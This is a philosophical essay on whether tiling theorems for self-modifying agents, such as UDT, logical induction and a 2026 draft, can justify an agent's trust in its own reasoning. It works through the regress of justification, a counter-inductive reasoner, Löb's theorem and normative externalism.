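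That matters more if coherentists are right that beliefs can only be justified by supporting one another. An agent that acts on proofs treats each of its theorems as true but can't accept the general claim that all its theorems are true, so its beliefs don't fully support its actions. A tiling theorem could close that gap, which a coherentist would count as part of a justification, though not all of it.

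One contributor to an online discussion of the regress recommended tiling agents as the next topic for anyone who has questioned the naive demand for justification. The contributor argued that a reasoner is already some sort of machine and will keep running as it has, so it won't lose its knowledge just because it can't justify it. The remaining problems are self-trust and how a reasoner can achieve things over time. On this view, a tiling theorem answers a more useful question than the sceptic's, but it doesn't refute the sceptic.

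Yudkowsky gave consistency a smaller role in his 2008 essay on recursive justification: "The point is not to be reflectively consistent. The point is to win." He thought that someone who examines their own reasoning in order to win will become more consistent as a result. But other things can also make a reasoner consistent.

### The counter-inductor

Yudkowsky also imagined minds that think an event becomes less likely the more often it has happened. When asked why they keep using a rule that never seems to work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

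Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). A signal lamp that has worked on each of the last 100 mornings then has a 101/102 chance of working tomorrow, or about 99 per cent. A *counter-inductor* replaces s with the number of times the thing did *not* happen. It gives the lamp a 1/102 chance of working, so it predicts a failure, as it wrongly did on each of those 100 mornings.

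Now the counter-inductor examines its own method, which has made 100 predictions, all wrong. Laplace's rule gives the next prediction a 1/102 chance of being right. The counter-inductor's rule gives it a 101/102 chance, which is also its confidence that the lamp will fail, so its assessment of its method is consistent with its prediction about the lamp.

If each correct prediction earns $1, the agent expects to earn about 99 cents tomorrow if it keeps its rule and about 1 cent if it hands over to a successor that uses Laplace's rule. So it keeps its rule and prefers successors that share it. After a thousand failed predictions, it would be even more confident in its rule.

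Some readers of the essay doubted that there could be such a mind. One asked for a full description of its beliefs, which is possible for a simple case. An urn starts with one white and one black ball. Each morning a ball is drawn and put back together with a new ball of the *other* colour, and a white draw means that the lamp works. After 100 white draws the urn holds 1 white ball and 101 black ones, so the chance of white is 1/102. Someone who is certain that the lamp follows this urn obeys every law of probability and has the counter-inductor's expectations, which would be correct if the lamp did follow the urn.

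The objection only needs a reasoner that is counter-inductive about lamps and its own forecasts of them, but sensible about arithmetic. A reasoner that applied counter-induction to everything would have other problems, because it should expect its memory to fail tomorrow on the grounds that it has always worked, and expect to drop its rule on the grounds that it has always kept it.

The counter-inductor also has to be extremely dogmatic. Under the urn model, the chance of 100 white draws in a row is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 and so on down to 1/101. Under Laplace's rule it is 1/101, which is larger by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁸. If the counter-inductor had started with even a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that Laplace's rule was right, it would have changed its mind after about 70 mornings. It avoids this by giving Laplace's rule essentially no chance, and a reasoner can do that and still tile.

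The existing theorems do not exclude the counter-inductor either. Demski and colleagues specify that the probabilities in their theorems are the agent's subjective beliefs. The assumptions of their most developed theorem restrict what self-modifications can do and how the agent's expectations relate to one another. None of them requires the expectations to be accurate, so a UDT 1.0 agent with the counter-inductor's beliefs could meet them all and have no wish to change.

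Counting minds to show that the good ones outnumber the bad would not help either. Another reader pointed out that a device that reverses a mind's predictions would turn any ordinary mind into a counter-inductor, and a second device would turn it back, so the two kinds match one for one. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection, rather than chance, produced human minds. That is a good reason to think human reasoning is connected to the world, but it comes from biology and does not depend on a tiling theorem.

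### Endorsement that is too strong

Perhaps the counter-inductor's endorsement is too weak, and a sceptic should ask for a guarantee. Yudkowsky used three calculators to explain what then goes wrong. The first works out 2 + 3 and shows 5. The second works out what it will itself show when somebody presses 2 + 3, so it could show 54 and be correct. The third works out what the first will show, perhaps by tracing its transistors, and also shows 5. He compared the first to Peano arithmetic (PA), the second to a version of PA that assumes its own soundness, and the third to PA+1.

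By Löb's theorem, the version of the theory that asserts its own soundness is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including 2 + 3 = 54. A sceptic who insists on a full guarantee can get one only from such a theory, and getting it is a reason to reject the theory.

Having each theory prove that the next one is sound doesn't help. The procrastination paradox showed that if such a series is endless, every theory in it has false theorems.

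A reasoner can consistently give itself a weaker endorsement, as a logical inductor does when it trusts its later prices. The value of such an endorsement depends on which other reasoners would give themselves the same one. The philosopher Barnett discusses sources that vouch for themselves, using examples loosely adapted from Raymond Smullyan's puzzles about knights, knaves and fools. In a simple version, an island has 100 knights, who always tell the truth, 100 knaves, who always lie, and 100 fools, who answer at random. A visitor asks everyone, "Are you a knight?"

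All 100 knights say yes, and so do all 100 knaves and about 50 of the 100 fools. A yes therefore raises the chance that somebody is a knight from 33 to 40 per cent, but it raises the chance that they are a knave by the same amount. The question screens out some people who are erratic, but nobody who is consistently wrong, as the counter-inductor is.

The comparison may be unfair to proofs, because an islander's word is only testimony. An agent that uses its own logic to prove a tiling theorem about that logic is giving what philosophers call a *rule-circular* argument, one that defends a rule of inference partly by following that rule. Barnett notes that whether such arguments are defective is an open question, whereas bootstrapping like Roxanne's with her petrol gauge is clearly defective.

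But bad rules can also pass rule-circular tests. Someone who commits the fallacy of inferring A from B and "if A, then B" can use that same rule to argue, "If my rule is reliable, then snow is cold. Snow is cold. So my rule is reliable."

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) was mostly optimistic about circular defences of this general kind, but they help only someone whose method is already reliable.

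### Where the trust comes back

A tiling theorem has premises that someone has to accept. In parametric polymorphism, for example, only a person outside the system can conclude that the agent's actions will always be safe, and that person uses principles that the agent's theory lacks. We then have to trust the person's reasoning, which needs justification as much as the agent's did.

The theorems about UDT include the trust among their assumptions, one of which Demski and colleagues themselves called "bold and unjustifiable". The theorem that omits that assumption still requires the agent to value its future choice as highly as if it had already found the best choice.

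Better theorems could have weaker assumptions, but the regress would remain. If the premises include the agent's trust in its own judgement, the argument assumes what the sceptic questions. If the agent learned the premises some other way, perhaps by testing, it has to trust the tests. If the premises only have to be true, and the agent doesn't have to know them, it may be trustworthy but can't give a sceptic any reason to think so. The theorem can still be true and useful, but a defence of the agent's reasoning can't start with it.

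### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of tiling can accept that bad reasoners pass the test and still value it because failing it counts against a reasoner. A method that recommends its own replacement gives us a reason to doubt it, which is why Demski and colleagues treat tiling as a condition of rationality.

But good methods can also fail the test. An agent that uses ZFC can't approve a copy of itself by proof because ZFC is, presumably, consistent. If the test requires a proof of full soundness, only inconsistent theories pass. The environment can also reward self-modification unfairly. For example, an excellent program may well rewrite itself in another programming language if somebody pays $1,000 to any program that does. Failure to tile counts against a method only after one has ruled out these explanations, as one can for the causal decision theorist who wishes it could keep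 its threats. Even in that case, some philosophers deny that the wish shows a mistake.

Another reply is that premises can be easier to accept than the conclusion they imply. Suppose the timetable program has separate evidence for each of five independent premises, each 95 per cent likely. The probability that all five hold is about 77 per cent, so the conclusion is at least that likely. If the program had previously given the conclusion a probability of only 60 per cent, it now has reason to raise that estimate.

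This reply works when the evidence for a premise doesn't come from the agent's trust in itself. The program could test Fine-Grained Fairness by taking the same actions with and without changing its code and comparing the payoffs. It has no such test for the premise that its decisions are good by its own standards. It must also learn sensibly from the tests. A counter-inductor that had seen the payoffs match 100 times would expect them to differ next time. So the reply works for a reasoner that already has some method worth trusting, but it doesn't answer a sceptic who doubts every method at once.

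The most ambitious reply comes from the 2026 draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. Its bound on the agent's wish to modify itself uses only the agent's own estimates, including its probabilities of having picked the wrong act. The agent takes the act with the highest estimated value and doesn't need a further belief that its beliefs are accurate, so the regress of beliefs about beliefs doesn't start. The draft therefore presents the result as needing no additional assumption of self-trust.

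The draft shows that an agent can act without justifying its reasoning at ever higher levels. But the word "additional" matters, because the theorem already assumes that the agent's estimates come to match the rewards it gets. Without that assumption, the estimates could all come from the agent itself and still be wrong.

The draft also argues for a converse. Under its assumptions about how payoffs are arranged, the agent's average wish to modify itself shrinks to zero only if its estimates and probabilities meet the draft's standard of accuracy. If this held for agents in general, tiling would imply a kind of reliability, and the sceptic's objection would be much weaker.

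An agent that never wants to change itself doesn't necessarily have accurate estimates. If it always valued every act at $50, it would never want to change, but its estimates would have no relation to the actual rewards. The draft's proof shows that an agent with bad estimates goes on losing money, but not that the agent notices. The draft's own agents can't keep bad estimates forever, because their learning rule makes them test any claim that an act pays more and lower any estimate that the rewards don't support. Their accuracy comes from that rule, and they would be just as accurate if nobody had proved that they tile.

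### What each kind of theorem supports

None of these theorems supports the claim of entitlement. They differ on the other three.

| Theorem | Keeping | Endorsement | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theory proves its full soundness schema | Approves anything | None without contradiction | No, it is inconsistent |
| Infinite descent | Yes, with a new theory each time | Each theory endorses only the next | No, every theory has false theorems |
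| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals that divide into time steps | Partly, with κ − 1 in place of κ | Yes, but only an outsider can prove it |
| Assertibility | Only with a rule for any number of layers | Theorems are assertible, not true | For arithmetic, if the axioms are sound |
| Self-trust for logical induction | Not covered, since it is about beliefs | Yes, with an error that shrinks | In the long run, because no fast trader can exploit the prices |
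| UDT 1.0, with reasoning about its own rule | No strict wish to change | Yes, given the agent's faith in its choice | No |
| The 2026 draft | On average, in the long run | Yes, by the agent's own estimates | Assumed |

Logical induction does best on reliability because it requires that no fast trader can get rich by trading against its prices. A counter-inductor fails this requirement, and so can't be a logical inductor, because a trader could get rich by buying its shares in "the lamp will work" at 1 cent each. The self-trust theorem follows from the same requirement, but it isn't what makes the prices reliable. It therefore explains how a reliable reasoner can also endorse itself, which is the most one could reasonably want from endorsement.

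### Uncertainty at every level

Demski thinks the regress stops if we only want to describe a reasoner. Human logic, for example, is then just the set of arguments that people in fact respond to. But if we ask how one should reason, we can keep questioning every assumption, including assumptions about what counts as a good way to change one's mind. He doesn't want a foundation that is exempt from this, but he also isn't satisfied with philosophers who reject foundations, because they seem to him to be giving up on the question.

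Demski would rather have a formal theory of an agent that can be uncertain at every level, with beliefs about the world, beliefs about what makes a hypothesis good, beliefs about how to judge that, and so on. One objection is that the theory itself becomes one more level. Demski replied with a comparison from mathematics. Among the ordinals, ω + 1 comes after ω, so a theory at level ω would need another above it. Cardinal numbers measure only the size of a collection, and adding one thing to an infinite collection doesn't change its size. He wants a level that works like an infinite cardinal and also oversees itself.

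That sounds dangerously like a theory with its own soundness schema, so it can work only if the oversight falls short of a guarantee. Demski's idea of self-trust does fall short of one. An agent with this kind of self-trust has some idea of what a good thinking process is, and it trusts the next result of such a process but not a belief that comes from a disruption to it.

Uncertainty of this kind would correct many counter-inductors, because one that gave Laplace's rule any reasonable chance of being right would soon be using it. But being open to doubt at every level helps only if the agent gives more weight to rules that have predicted well. An agent that favoured the rules with the worst records would make worse predictions every morning.

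A reader similarly objected that any formal theory has fixed assumptions, so there must be something the agent can't change its mind about. The reader added that a system that really could revise anything would be limited only by physics. Demski compared his goal to a programmable computer, which has fixed hardware but can run almost any program. He wants something between such a computer and an ideal learner that can never abandon the standard rule for updating probabilities. This seems a fair answer to the practical worry, though it still leaves something fixed.

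He has not yet built such an agent. He examined one design, based on layers of quantilizers, and concluded that it didn't meet one of his requirements because it couldn't fully reinterpret the feedback people gave it.

Philosophers face the same regress in ethics and decision theory. Somebody unsure which decision theory is right can turn to a theory for choosing between them, but may be unsure about that theory too. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, looked for cases in which the successive levels of theory converge on one answer.

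For example, suppose one decision theory assigns an act a value of $0 and another assigns it $100. Two higher-level theories both average these values, but one gives the first value a weight of 40 per cent and the other gives it 60 per cent, so their results are $60 and $40. If the next level averages those results with the same weights, it gets $48 and $52. The difference shrinks to a fifth of its size at each level, and the values approach $50. If the first two values had been $900 and $1,000, they would have approached $950 instead, so the values can converge without converging on what the act is worth.

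### Having a right to begin

The alternative is that some standard applies to a reasoner whatever the reasoner thinks of it. *Metanormative Regress* defends the suggestion that the regress forces us to accept this kind of view, called *normative externalism*. If externalism also holds for reasoning in general, a person can be right to learn from experience without first proving that they should, and the counter-inductor can be wrong even though it breaks no rule it accepts.

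Under externalism, a tiling theorem has a modest role in questions of entitlement. On Crispin Wright's account, people lose an entitlement if they get sufficient reason to think that what they trusted is false. Discovering that one's method recommends its own replacement might be such a reason, and a tiling theorem can show that the method won't do so. The theorem can thus protect an entitlement, but it can't create one, because the reasoner had to use the method to prove it.
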